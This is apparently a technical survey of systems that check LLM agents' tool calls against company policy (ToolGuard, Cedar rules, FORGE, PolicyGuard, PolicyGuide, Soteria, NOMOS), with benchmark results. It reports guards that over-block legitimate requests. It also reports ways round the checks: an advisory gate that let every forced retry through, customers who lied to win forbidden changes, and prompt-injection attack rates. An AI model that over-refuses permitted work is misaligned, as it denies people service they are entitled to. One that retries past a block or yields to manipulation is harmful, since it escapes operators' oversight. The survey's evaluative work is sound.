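Writing such checks takes a programmer who understands both the policy and the tools. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for most of this work. Its system, ToolGuard, starts from the policy document, the tool schema and a description of the data that the tools use.

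For each tool, a model lists the policy clauses that apply and copies the supporting passages. It then looks for clauses it missed, splits compound clauses into single conditions and merges duplicates. Next, it determines whether a program could check each clause before the call with the information available then. If not, it archives the clause with an explanation for a human expert. For example, the airline policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, requires insurance for some later cancellations, and requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation. ToolGuard should attach all three conditions to `cancel_reservation`.

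The model also writes example requests that comply with each clause and others that violate it. In one compliant example, a customer cancels an insured basic economy flight for a reason the insurance covers. A person can review the clauses and examples in an interface that shows which parts of the document are not linked to a tool.

Zwerdling and colleagues mapped the airline policy to its 14 tools by hand and compared the models' mappings with their own. GPT-4o's references were right 88% of the time, but it found only 77% of the relevant passages. They consider the missing passages the more serious problem, because a reviewer can delete a wrong reference more easily than notice an absent one. When they added irrelevant retail policies to the document, GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.65. A real company's policies are likely to be longer and messier than the few pages in this benchmark,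 so human review matters more there.

### Writing guard code until the tests pass

Next, ordinary software generates a code skeleton from the tool schema, with data types, tool signatures and an empty guard function for each tool. The airline's skeleton is more than 800 lines long. A model turns each example into a test and makes up any tool responses the test needs. For example, to test a booking for three passengers on a flight with two seats left, it writes a fake flight lookup response that lists two economy seats.

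The model then writes a separate function for each clause. A type checker and the tests run on the code, and the model revises the code until every test passes or it runs out of attempts. A tool's guard runs the functions for all of that tool's clauses and allows the call only if every function succeeds. The functions can use the call's arguments, the conversation so far and any read-only tool.

As an illustration, a Python guard for the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" could look like this:

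```python
# Illustration, not output from ToolGuard
def guard_basic_economy(call, tools):
    booking = tools.get_reservation_details(call.reservation_id)
    same_flights = flight_ids(call.flights) == flight_ids(booking.flights)
    if booking.cabin == "basic_economy" and not same_flights:
        raise PolicyViolation("Basic economy flights cannot be modified.")
```

The helper function `flight_ids` lists each flight's number and date. Without the comparison, the guard would refuse legitimate cabin upgrades, as Yu and colleagues' compiled rule does. One compliant example, in which a basic economy customer upgrades and keeps the same flights, would have exposed the mistake.

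Tests don't catch every mistake, because the model writes both the tests and the code from the same reading of the policy. If it misunderstands a clause, the code can pass tests that contain the same error. The code can also settle a question that the policy leaves open. After a customer upgrades to economy, the record no longer says "basic_economy", so this guard would allow a change of flights. That permits the disputed two-step route, even though nobody at the airline has decided to allow it.

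### ToolGuard's results and a retest on newer models

Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 tests by hand for the six tools that change data. Starting from the human mapping of clauses to tools, GPT-4.1's code passed 82% of the tests on average, and GPT-4o's passed 31%. GPT-4.1's code passed 75% when it worked from GPT-4o's mapping instead. The guards failed more often on requests they should have allowed, which the researchers attribute to invented code that kept the guards from finishing. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a simpler method: a single model call turned the airline policy into 16 rules, which gave the right verdict on 32 of 33 hand-written tests. The two sets of tests differ, but the result suggests that writing the code is no longer the main difficulty for a policy this short.

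The live test of ToolGuard used the 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The guards raised Pass^1 from 0.450 to 0.685 and Pass^10 from 0.227 to 0.500. Reminding the agent of the policy before each action raised Pass^10 only to 0.273. The guards' gains are large, but the correct response in these tasks is usually to refuse, so blocking too much would barely lower the score.

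Kang and colleagues later ran ToolGuard on all 50 airline tasks with newer models. The agent should refuse in 24 of the tasks and make a change in the other 26. The table gives Pass^4 percentages without and with ToolGuard, in that order.

| Agent's model | All 50 tasks | 24 tasks to refuse | 26 tasks to carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46 → 52 | 75 → 88 | 19 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 → 58 | 96 → 100 | 50 → 19 |
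| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 → 44 | 75 → 79 | 23 → 12 |

Without guards, Claude already refused reliably in 23 of the 24 tasks that called for it, so ToolGuard could improve only one. With ToolGuard, the number of legitimate changes that Claude completed in all four attempts fell from 13 to 5. A guard can add less when an agent already follows the policy well, so the guard's false refusals matter more.

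Kang and colleagues compared ToolGuard with their own system, and their setup may have put ToolGuard at a disadvantage. They say its guards cannot read the conversation, but Zwerdling and colleagues list the conversation as one of the guards' inputs. A guard that cannot see a customer's "yes" cannot reliably enforce a clause that requires confirmation. Still, the loss on legitimate requests is large enough to worry anyone who deploys generated guards without testing them on such requests. Developers can already deploy generated guards in Langflow, a tool for building agents. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a ToolGuard component that generates guard code and stores it for later runs.

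### The airline sentence as a Cedar rule

Python can express almost any check, but this flexibility makes Python code hard for another program to analyse. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates policies into Cedar instead. Cedar is a small, open-source language from Amazon Web Services for writing authorization rules, which specify who may do what. Amazon's policy service for agents also uses Cedar.

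Each request to Cedar names a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource (what the action applies to), and can include a record of other facts called the context. A `permit` rule allows requests that match it, and a `forbid` rule overrides any permission. Suppose a general `permit` rule already covers the airline agent's tools. The sentence about basic economy could then become this rule:

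```
// Illustration, not output from the pipeline
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"update_reservation_flights",
    resource
) when {
    context.cabin == "basic_economy" &&
    context.flights_change
};
```

A manager at the airline could probably read this rule and agree with it. But Cedar cannot look up the reservation, so before each request another program has to fetch the cabin, compare the old and new flights, and put both results in the context. The Python guard includes those steps, but a reader of the Cedar rule has to trust that `flights_change` means what its name suggests. The other program also has to supply any facts the rule needs from earlier in the conversation, because Cedar keeps no memory between requests.

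### A generator with two critics

Mondl and colleagues first use ordinary software to derive a Cedar schema from the definitions of the agent's tools. The schema lists the available actions and the type of each fact in the context. Gemini 3 Pro then drafts a set of rules from the schema, the tool definitions, the agent's system prompt and the policy.

Two critics examine the draft. The deterministic critic runs Cedar's tools, which find syntax errors, references to things that are not in the schema, rules that have no effect and rules that conflict. It sends any errors back to the generator, up to three times. The other critic, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the rules with the original text and scores them against a rubric. A second call to the same model checks its judgment.

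The deterministic critic would catch a misspelled tool name, but not an airline rule that tested for "economy" instead of "basic_economy", because both are valid text. Only the model critic could detect that the rule applies to the wrong customers. Unlike ToolGuard, neither critic runs the rules on sample requests, so the loop doesn't directly show that a permitted action gets through.

### What the blocked medical runs show

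Mondl and colleagues tested their rules on the 88-clause medical policy by replaying recorded runs of the medical agent and noting which ones Cedar would have blocked. They did not measure whether an agent could still do its job under the rules. In the "raw" runs, the agent wrote its own web requests. In the "baseline" runs, it had eight dedicated tools. The "guardrail" runs kept those tools and added checks that Hong and colleagues wrote by hand. In the adversarial tasks, the user tried to manipulate the agent into violating the policy.

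| Tasks | Condition | Blocked, all runs | Blocked, runs that tried to write to a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary | Baseline | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary | Guardrail | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | Raw | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial | Baseline | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial | Guardrail | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

Mondl and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the new pipeline enforces more of the policy than the 23 clauses Hong and colleagues enforced by hand, and so finds more violations. They say that Cedar's block rate is consistently higher than the violation rate Hong and colleagues measured, but in the raw condition it is lower, at 30.3% against 39.0% on ordinary tasks and 72% against 78% on adversarial ones.

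The paper also doesn't report how many of the 88 clauses its rules cover. Its appendix lists 39 prohibitions, of which 19 cite the policy and 20 cite the code of the hand-written guardrails, which Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed into Cedar to make the comparison fairer. The claim of greater coverage may be true, since a single Cedar rule can cover several clauses, but a count of blocked runs can't establish it.

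None of the 300 ordinary tasks requires the agent to break the policy, yet Cedar blocked all 89 raw runs that tried to write to a record. A single rule forbidding every write would have scored the same. The confirmation rule is almost that strict. It allows a write only if the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed in the latest message. It fired 416 times across the experiment, as did a second rule that depends on the same condition.

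These blocks are defensible because the policy requires confirmation before every write, and an agent that never asks for it breaks the policy even when the task is harmless. In live use, the agent could read the refusal, ask the user and try again. A recorded agent cannot react to a block, so a replay doesn't show what would have happened next.

The guardrail runs make that defence less convincing. In these runs the agent already worked under hand-written checks, including a tool for obtaining the user's confirmation, and Cedar still blocked 85 of the 86 runs with a write. Hong and colleagues reported that 67% of runs in this condition succeeded, or about 200 of 300, but Cedar left only 133 unblocked. If these are the same recorded runs, Cedar would have interrupted at least 67 that passed the hand-written checks and completed their task.

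Some of the printed rules are also stricter than the policy. The policy requires the agent to ask the user whether a duplicate entry is intentional, but the rule forbids all duplicates because the system does not record the user's answer. Two other rules together mean that a routine order can pass only if it states no priority. One, copied from the hand-written code, requires any stated priority to be "stat" (the medical term for "immediately"). The other follows the policy and forbids "stat" unless the user has asked for urgency.

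Figures from Mondl and colleagues imply that Cedar also blocked 94 runs with no attempt to write in the baseline condition on ordinary tasks, although they write that it cannot block such runs. One rule that applies to reading limits a query to 50 records, and it fired 139 times. The policy says only that the agent should retrieve what it needs, so whoever wrote the rule chose the limit.

The evidence suggests a mix of correct enforcement and substantial over-blocking, but the experiment cannot show how much there is of each. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly strict rules lead developers to turn protection off altogether. To find out whether their own rules are too strict, they would need to run a live agent that asks for confirmation properly and count how many of its legitimate writes go through.

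### AgentSpec: rules that a model drafts in a rule language

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language for agents such as coding assistants, household robots and self-driving cars. Each rule has a trigger, one or more predicates to check and a response. For example, before a money transfer, a rule may check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to approve. Other responses stop the agent, run a fixed corrective action or have the model reconsider. The predicates are small Python functions that a person or a model can write.

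The first set of rules, written by people, stopped every hazardous action on the robot's tasks and lowered success on safe tasks only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, draft rules from three sample rules, a tenth of the risky cases, and descriptions of the agent and its tools. They report that the drafted rules for the robot had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%.

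Taken at face value, a recall of 71% means that the rules would miss 29 of every 100 dangerous instructions. These misses are harder to notice than false refusals. A user who cannot get a plant watered will complain, but a missing rule produces no error message, and the operator may learn of it only after an accident. High precision does not rule out such misses, because precision is calculated only from the actions that the rules stopped.

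However, Wang and colleagues have probably swapped the two labels. Their table gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is the definition of recall. That figure matches 215 of the 225 risky robot cases they kept for testing, whereas no whole number of cases out of 225 gives 70.96%. If the rules stopped 303 cases in total and 215 of them were risky, the precision would be 70.96%. On this reading, o1's rules missed ten risky cases but also blocked 88 safe ones.

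Wang and colleagues describe generated rules that block safe actions and others that miss unsafe ones. When asked to prevent harm from pouring liquids, o1 banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. The human-written rule checks what the robot is pouring onto. o1's code also did not flag putting a kettle full of wine on the stove as unsafe.

The drafts for other agents had similar gaps. For the coding assistant, o1's rules stopped 87.26% of the risky cases, but some protected only the files named in the examples and missed similar files in the same system directories. The self-driving car's rules prevented a violation in five of eight scenarios. One limited the car's speed in fog or rain only in the fast lane, and another made it stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the human-written rule adjusted the car's following distance. Wang and colleagues recommend writing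 the requirements more precisely, which returns part of the work to the people who write the policy.

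## Enforcing rules about the order of steps and what the user said

The airline policy requires the agent to describe a booking and get the customer's explicit "yes" before making it. In one conversation, the agent reads out the flight and the price and waits for the "yes". In another, it books the same flight for the same customer without asking. The two booking calls have the same name and arguments, so a check that examines only the call will either block the first booking wrongly or allow the second wrongly. A rule to identify the customer first has the same problem. Under the retail policy in τ²-bench, the agent must look customers up by email, or by name and zip code, even if they supply their own user ID. A later call with that ID looks the same whether or not the agent looked the customer up.

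Kang and colleagues worked out how much such a check loses. Let A be the pending call, H the history before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies, given both. A guard gives each call a score between 0 and 1, and its error is the squared distance from the truth, which is 1 for a compliant call and 0 for any other. The average error of the best guard that sees only A exceeds that of the best guard that sees both by

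E[ Var( p(H, A) | A ) ],

which measures how much p varies among histories that lead to the same call. If half of all identical booking calls follow a "yes" and half do not, the best available score is 0.5 and the error is 0.25. A guard that reads the conversation could bring the error down to 0. No amount of further analysis of the call would help, because the missing fact is not in it.

In another test of this, a model checked an airline agent's calls without seeing the conversation. The agent completed none of 104 runs that required a change, compared with 26% when the model could read the conversation.

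### How many requirements depend on order

In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) sorted the requirements of three τ²-bench policies by the information needed to check them. They counted a requirement as ordered only if an action has to wait for the outcome of another required action.

| Policy | Requirements | Call's arguments are enough | Needs the conversation or an earlier lookup | Ordered |
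|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 43 | 14 | 27 | 2 (4.7%) |
| Retail | 28 | 0 | 27 | 1 (3.6%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 1 | 22 | 27 (54.0%) |

A rule requiring consent before a booking does not count as an ordering rule here, because a check at the moment of booking can search the earlier conversation for that consent. The low figures for airline and retail therefore mean that a check on the final call can usually find the information it needs if it has access to the history, not that order is unimportant in those policies.

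In telecom, a guard on state-changing calls can enforce only part of the required order. To collect an overdue bill, the agent must confirm that the bill is overdue, send a payment request, tell the customer to look at it, wait for the customer to accept, take the payment, and check that the bill shows as paid before reporting success. A check on the payment call can cover the steps before it but cannot make the agent check the bill afterward. Most of the ordered requirements come from the technical support manual, where 20 of 21 requirements are ordered. Many of the repairs happen on the customer's phone, such as resetting its network settings and then restarting it, so the agent may finish a conversation without making a state-changing call for the guard to intercept.

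### FORGE: rules over a graph of events

One solution is to record the history outside the agent and write rules about it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, do this with a system called FORGE, which first circulated as PCAS. FORGE stores every message, tool call and tool result as a node in a graph. An edge between two nodes means the earlier event may have influenced the later one.

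The policy is a set of rules in Datalog, a database language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. In one case study, a coding agent may publish its code only after a security scan has covered every edit. Simplified, the rules are:

```
Covered(e)   :- Edit(e), PassedScan(s), DependsOn(s, e).
Uncovered(e) :- Edit(e), not Covered(e).
Deny(a)      :- Push(a), Uncovered(e).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". An edit is covered if a successful scan depends on it, and a scan can depend only on earlier edits. The agent can't scan clean code and then add a vulnerability. Datalog rules can refer to themselves, so a rule can follow a chain of influence of any length. Evaluation always finishes and gives a single answer.

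When the agent proposes an action, FORGE holds it and collects facts about the action and its arguments, the user's verified identity, and the events that led to the action. It evaluates the rules once the graph includes all of those events. If any rule derives `Deny`, even if another derives `Allow`, FORGE blocks the action and tells the agent why. If the rules derive only `Allow`, the action runs. If they derive neither, the operator's default applies.

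FORGE treats everything in a model's context as a possible influence on its next output, so with one agent and one conversation, the graph is little more than a timeline. The graph is more useful when several agents work at once. In another case study, agents that research drug side effects need a supervisor's approval before they query a government database, and each approval covers only one agent session. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials. With it, they made none and still reached the correct answer in every trial.

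### How people review FORGE's rules, and what they can miss

People can write the Datalog rules themselves or have a language model translate them from the policy. Palumbo and colleagues do not guarantee that the translation is correct. They call for checking, before deployment, that each relevant requirement has at least one rule (coverage) and that the policy text justifies each rule (faithfulness). Software can also search the rules for contradictions and redundancy.

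A rule can pass a casual review on both counts and still be too weak. This is FORGE's rule for consent to a booking:

```
Deny(a) :- Actions(a), is_tool(a, "book_reservation"),
           not UserConfirmed().
```

The brackets after `UserConfirmed` are empty, so the condition is not tied to a particular booking. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the confirmation can come from anywhere in the customer's earlier messages. Under this rule, a customer's "yes" to one booking also counts as agreement to the next.

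Datalog also can't interpret natural language, so something else has to decide whether a message counts as a "yes". According to Kang and colleagues, the published airline policy for PCAS searched messages for keywords from a hand-made list, which fails if a customer agrees in other words. FORGE can use a language model instead, but then the check depends on the model interpreting the message correctly.

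### FORGE's results

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with three models on the airline and retail tasks. The table gives Pass^4 percentages without and with FORGE.

| Agent's model | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.0 → 72.0 | 77.2 → 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.0 → 62.0 | 64.0 → 67.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76.0 → 68.0 | 74.6 → 77.2 |
| Average | 58.0 → 67.3 | 71.9 → 74.6 |

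The average airline gain comes from GPT-5.2, since the changes for Claude and Gemini cancel out. FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of an airline task and a model. Among those 33, the share in which all four attempts succeeded rose by 45.5 percentage points, or 15 combinations. Blocking therefore seems to help agents recover when they are about to break a rule.

The checks also add little delay. The median decision took less than a millisecond, and average running time on these tasks rose by less than 7%.

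On AgentDojo, FORGE used a stricter policy, which checks whether the user asked for an action and where its target came from. In agents that already received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results, this policy cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. It also cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%, a drop that would be too large for many businesses.

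### PolicyGuard: a model that reads the conversation

Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuard uses a language model to judge whether the customer agreed. Before deployment, a model turns the policy into a checklist for each state-changing tool. Some items require an earlier lookup, and others require an event in the conversation, such as the customer confirming after seeing a full summary.

When the agent proposes a state-changing call, PolicyGuard holds it and sends it to a second model, the verifier, along with the tool's checklist, the original policy and the conversation. The verifier marks each item as met or not met and then passes or blocks the call. It may accept facts such as a ticket's cabin class only from tool results, not from the customer. If it blocks the call, it writes one to three sentences on what is missing and what the agent should do next. For example, if the agent tries to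 make a booking too early, the verifier might tell it to offer travel insurance and ask for confirmation.

Kang and colleagues used the same model as agent and verifier, so that a stronger verifier could not compensate for a weaker agent. The table gives Pass^4 percentages on the airline tasks without and with PolicyGuard.

| Model | All 50 tasks | 24 tasks to refuse | 26 tasks to carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
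| GPT 5.4 | 46 → 58 | 75 → 100 | 19 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 → 78 | 96 → 100 | 50 → 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 → 60 | 75 → 100 | 23 → 23 |

Unlike ToolGuard, PolicyGuard did not reduce the number of legitimate changes that any agent completed reliably. For GPT and Gemini, though, the whole gain came from better refusals.

When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own pending calls with the same policy and checklist, Pass^4 reached only 50%, so a separate verifier helps more than having the agent check its own calls. A verifier given the checklist but not the original policy blocked 60% of calls, compared with 44% when it had both. The policy text seems to help the verifier recognize when a checklist item doesn't apply.

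PolicyGuard acts only when the agent proposes a state-changing call, so it would not stop an agent from promising a refund in conversation or skipping a step in a phone repair. Of the 114 telecom tasks, GPT 5.4 completed one more in all four attempts with PolicyGuard than without it.

### PolicyGuide: a map of the whole procedure

PolicyGuide, released by the same researchers in August 2026, guides the agent through a procedure from the start. GPT 5.4 first compiles the policy into a workflow graph, whose nodes are steps and whose edges show which step may follow which. A node specifies who acts, what they should do, and what must be true for the step to count as done. Some nodes are decisions, such as whether an order is still pending, and others authorize a state-changing tool. The airline graph has 158 nodes.

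Software checks that every node is reachable, that every tool exists, and that the graph authorizes each state-changing tool somewhere. Kang and colleagues also checked the graphs against the policies by hand but did not edit them.

During a conversation, the verifier runs after each message from the customer and before the agent responds. It works in four steps:

1. It lists the customer's open requests, adding new ones and dropping any that the customer has abandoned.
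2. It starts from each request's stored position in the graph, or from the entry node if the request is new.
3. It moves forward through every step that the conversation and tool results show to be complete, and stops at the first incomplete one.
4. It tells the agent to do that step next.

Ordinary software stores the new position, so the verifier doesn't have to work out from memory how far a repair has got. If a customer asks for a particular flight to Los Angeles, an unguided agent may try to book it at once. PolicyGuide has the agent ask for the customer's user ID, then look up the profile, then work through the trip details, payment, insurance and confirmation. It authorizes the booking only after these steps.

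### When a check has to run

Kang and colleagues prove a theorem about when a verifier must run to keep an agent within a procedure. A partial conversation is valid if the agent could still complete it in a way that follows the procedure. A first deviation is an agent action that makes a valid conversation invalid. The theorem assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake and that the agent cannot override its refusals. The conversation is then guaranteed to stay valid if and only if the verifier runs before every possible first deviation.

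One direction of the proof follows the conversation step by step. The conversation starts out valid, and each new action either keeps it valid or is a first deviation, which the verifier blocks. For the other direction, suppose the verifier doesn't run before one possible first deviation. The agent can then reach that point and take the action, and nothing later can make the conversation valid again.

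A guard on state-changing calls is enough only if the first deviation is always one of those calls. In telecom, the first deviation can be telling the customer too early to restart the phone, which even a perfect guard on those calls would miss.

The theorem does not give PolicyGuide itself a guarantee. PolicyGuide runs mainly after customer messages, and an agent can take several actions between two of them. Its verifier is a language model that makes mistakes, and the agent can ignore most of its advice. The theorem is more useful as a guide to where checks belong than as evidence that PolicyGuide is safe.

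### What the graph and the verifier each contribute

The table compares Pass^4 percentages for GPT 5.4. ReAct is the ordinary agent, with the policy in its prompt and no guardrail.

| System | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 46.0 | 59.6 | 19.3 |
| ToolGuard | 52.0 | not tested | not tested |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0 | 60.5 | 20.2 |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0 | 61.4 | 61.4 |

The gain is very large in telecom, the domain with the most requirements about the order of steps. The retail gain is two tasks out of 114. On airline tasks, PolicyGuide's lead over ReAct is statistically significant, but its leads over ToolGuard and PolicyGuard are not. The airline graph also helped agents that run on Claude and Gemini.

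The telecom result may depend on the agent setup in the PolicyGuide experiments, where GPT 5.4 without a guardrail passed only 38.4% of tasks in a single attempt. The best agents on the public leaderboard passed more than 98%, so Palumbo and colleagues left telecom out of their tests. An agent that already handles telecom well would have much less to gain from a guardrail.

Kang and colleagues also tested variants of the system with parts removed. One variant gives the agent the graph in its prompt but has no external verifier. Another keeps the verifier but gives it the original policy instead of the graph. For retail and telecom, these tests used a smaller set of 40 tasks per domain.

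| Pass^4 (%) | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 46.0 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Graph in the agent's prompt, no verifier | 48.0 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| Verifier without the graph | 52.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| Full PolicyGuide | 62.0 | 72.5 | 67.5 |

On telecom, neither the procedure map nor the verifier helps much alone. An agent with only the map still has to keep track of its place in the procedure while it talks to the customer, and a verifier without the map has to work out the next step from pages of text each time. The retail column is less reliable, because the full system gains 15 points on these 40 tasks but less than two on all 114.

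### Reaching the right result by the right steps

A telecom agent can restore a customer's service without following the manual, and the benchmark's score would not show it. Two of the researchers therefore wrote a list of checks, such as diagnosing the fault before trying to fix it and testing the connection afterwards. They applied them to 160 runs of each system. A run counts as process-valid if it reaches the right result and passes every check that applies.

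| System | Successful runs | Process-valid runs | Process-valid share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 79 | 28 | 17.5% |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 | 13.1% |
| Graph in the agent's prompt, no verifier | 78 | 63 | 39.4% |
| Verifier without the graph | 104 | 68 | 42.5% |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 | 56.2% |

PolicyGuide has the most process-valid runs, but 52 of its 142 successful runs broke the procedure. When the agent only had the graph in its prompt, it succeeded much less often but followed the procedure in 81% of its successes, compared with 63% for PolicyGuide. PolicyGuide's lead over that variant therefore comes from finishing more tasks, not from following the steps more strictly.

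### The cost of PolicyGuide and its one-time block

The verifier added about $0.40 per conversation to the cost of the agent. It ran between seven and twelve times in an average conversation and wrote a long explanation each time. Conversations took more than five times as long as with ReAct, and the average retail task went from 35 to 194 seconds.

PolicyGuide blocks a state-changing call that its graph has not authorized, but only once. The verifier then runs again and advises the agent, and further state-changing calls go through until the customer's next message. Kang and colleagues call this an advisory gate. It keeps an agent from getting stuck when the verifier is wrong, but an agent can ignore the advice and try again. In a stress test from 13 saved points in earlier conversations, the gate stopped every first attempt and let through every immediate retry. When the researchers forced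 ten retries from each point, all 130 went through.

In ordinary use, agents may rarely retry like this. The researchers also simulated customers who lie persuasively about what they are entitled to. These customers succeeded in getting a forbidden change in 20% of attempts against ReAct, 12.5% against PolicyGuard and 8.7% against PolicyGuide. With 80 attempts per system, the two guardrails differ by only three successful attacks, too few to show which is safer. For payments and other actions that are hard to undo, an operator would want a gate that blocks the action until the missing step is complete. Kang and colleagues suggest this as an extension but have not tested it.

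### Rules that require the agent to do something

Some clauses require the agent to take an extra action. For example, one policy for an in-car voice assistant requires it to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. Blocking the air conditioning would not close the windows, and it would leave the driver hot.

In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026) have a language model compile this clause into a rule with five parts: a tool that reads the window positions, the data fields to check, the comparison "greater than", the threshold of 20, and the command that closes a window. Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are at 0% and 10%. If the assistant drafts a call that only turns on the air conditioning, the software returns the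 draft with two commands to add, one to close each front window.

The software first estimates the state of the car after the draft's own actions. If a draft also opened every window to 50%, the software would therefore return it with commands to close them all. Other fixed checks hold an action until the assistant has read the data a rule depends on, or until the driver has said "yes" where the policy requires it.

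In a competition with 30 hidden tasks, the system solved 53.3% of them in all three attempts, compared with 50.0% for the organizers' baseline, a difference of one task. It used more than four times as many tokens and took 19.2 seconds per turn, compared with the baseline's 3.2. It did worst on ambiguous requests. Bouchekir and colleagues explain that code can check whether the assistant asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether it needed to ask.

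*MENTOR*, by Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*

MENTOR keeps track of duties that can stay open for many steps. In the paper's example, a travel manual requires the agent to check the distance before any booking. One rule in temporal logic forbids booking a route until the agent has checked that route's distance, and another keeps the booking on a list of open duties until it succeeds. MENTOR reminds the agent of open duties, suggests a permitted next call, and normally stops it from finishing early. With GPT-5.4 mini on one set of 47 tasks, the share of tasks completed in all five attempts rose from 62% to 77%. Anand and colleagues say that MENTOR is unsuitable for work that involves talking to people, because it checks only tool calls.

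### Soteria: checking a plan before the agent acts

A guard that judges one step at a time may detect a problem only after the agent has made changes it can't undo. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) therefore has the agent write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a small program with branches. For example, it might cancel a reservation if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours and decline otherwise. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then tries to prove that every path through the plan follows the rules. If the proof fails, the planner gets the reason and can revise the plan up to eight times.

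One airline rule requires the agent to check that the customer has not already flown any part of a reservation before cancelling it. In slightly simplified notation, Soteria's version is

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NotFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true.

The formula requires every cancellation c to follow a check c′ on the same reservation that returned "true". Because the formula names the reservation, a check on one trip cannot authorize the cancellation of another. FORGE's consent rule lacks this protection. Soteria can also require later steps. For example, if the agent has to read a file back after writing it, the verifier rejects any plan with a successful path that omits the read.

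The agent may depart from its plan, and some plans never pass verification, so a monitor also checks each call as the agent works. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the remaining steps of the plan to find another way to continue.

With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best other method. It had no violations on any benchmark, but He and colleagues counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Most of the compliance comes from the monitor rather than the verified plan. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini had 13 violations with an unverified plan, 12 with verified plans built from reusable parts, and none once the researchers added the monitor.

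People spent a few hours per benchmark writing and checking the rules. On airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria cost $0.80 per task, compared with $0.32 without a guardrail, because it makes a new plan each time the customer replies. Its formulas refer only to tool calls and their results, so Soteria cannot verify that a customer said "yes" unless a tool records the answer.

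## Finding faulty rules before they are enforced

The retail policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation. When Yu and colleagues had a language model turn this clause into a rule, the rule blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. The agent can authenticate customers only by using two of those tools, `find_user_id_by_email` and `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, so under this rule it could never have used any tool.

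A supervisor who understood the clause's purpose would let an employee look a customer up. Software that applies the clause literally refuses the lookup in every conversation because the agent hasn't yet authenticated the customer. Yu and colleagues therefore treat rules from a model as untrusted until other software has checked them. Their compiler, NOMOS, does this, and they counted the faults it found. Their company has not released NOMOS, but the paper includes every rule it enforced.

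### How NOMOS writes a rule

Each rule has five parts:

r = (id, type, tools, predicate, clause).

In the basic economy rule, the predicate is `cabin_is_basic_economy` and the only tool is `update_reservation_flights`. NOMOS copies the policy sentence into the clause so that an auditor can compare it with the rule. The type is either forbidden, which blocks the rule's tools while the predicate is true, or precondition, which blocks them until the predicate becomes true.

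When a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call, whereas a forbidden rule lets it through. For example, the precondition `user_confirmed` blocks the call if the system has no record of a "yes". NOMOS prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization. The airline sentence became a forbidden rule, so by this logic it cannot stop an agent that changes a reservation without first fetching the record. None of the ten airline rules requires that lookup.

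The compiler works in four passes:

1. Parse: software splits the document into clauses and records the section each one came from.
2. Extract: a language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It does this five times, because its output varies from one attempt to the next.
3. Resolve: software checks every candidate and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. It keeps only the combinations of type, predicate and tool that a majority of the five extractions produced.
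4. Materialize: software writes out the surviving rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

In the second pass, the model only names the tools and completes the phrase "block when" with a condition from a fixed list, which a person has to prepare for each domain. Software then derives the rule's type from the condition. In earlier tests, when the model could phrase rules freely, some came out inverted and blocked the permitted case. Yu and colleagues report that the fixed list ended this problem.

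### Checks that compare names

The third pass checks the candidate rule using the tool schema and two tables about the predicates. One lists the tools that can lift each predicate's block, and the other lists the arguments each predicate reads. Every check only compares names, so the pass takes milliseconds and needs no model or theorem prover.

- Satisfiability: NOMOS rejects a rule if no tool in the domain could ever lift its block. The model proposed an authentication rule for the airline, which has no authentication tool.
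- Wildcards: NOMOS rejects a rule for "every tool" if it cannot narrow the rule to particular tools.
- Write scope: a confirmation rule may cover only state-changing tools. The model had applied the airline's confirmation clause to eight read-only tools as well, so customers would have had to approve a flight status check.
- Arguments: a predicate cannot work on a tool that lacks the argument it reads, so NOMOS removes that tool from the rule. Five airline candidates applied the insurance clause to the tool for changing flights.
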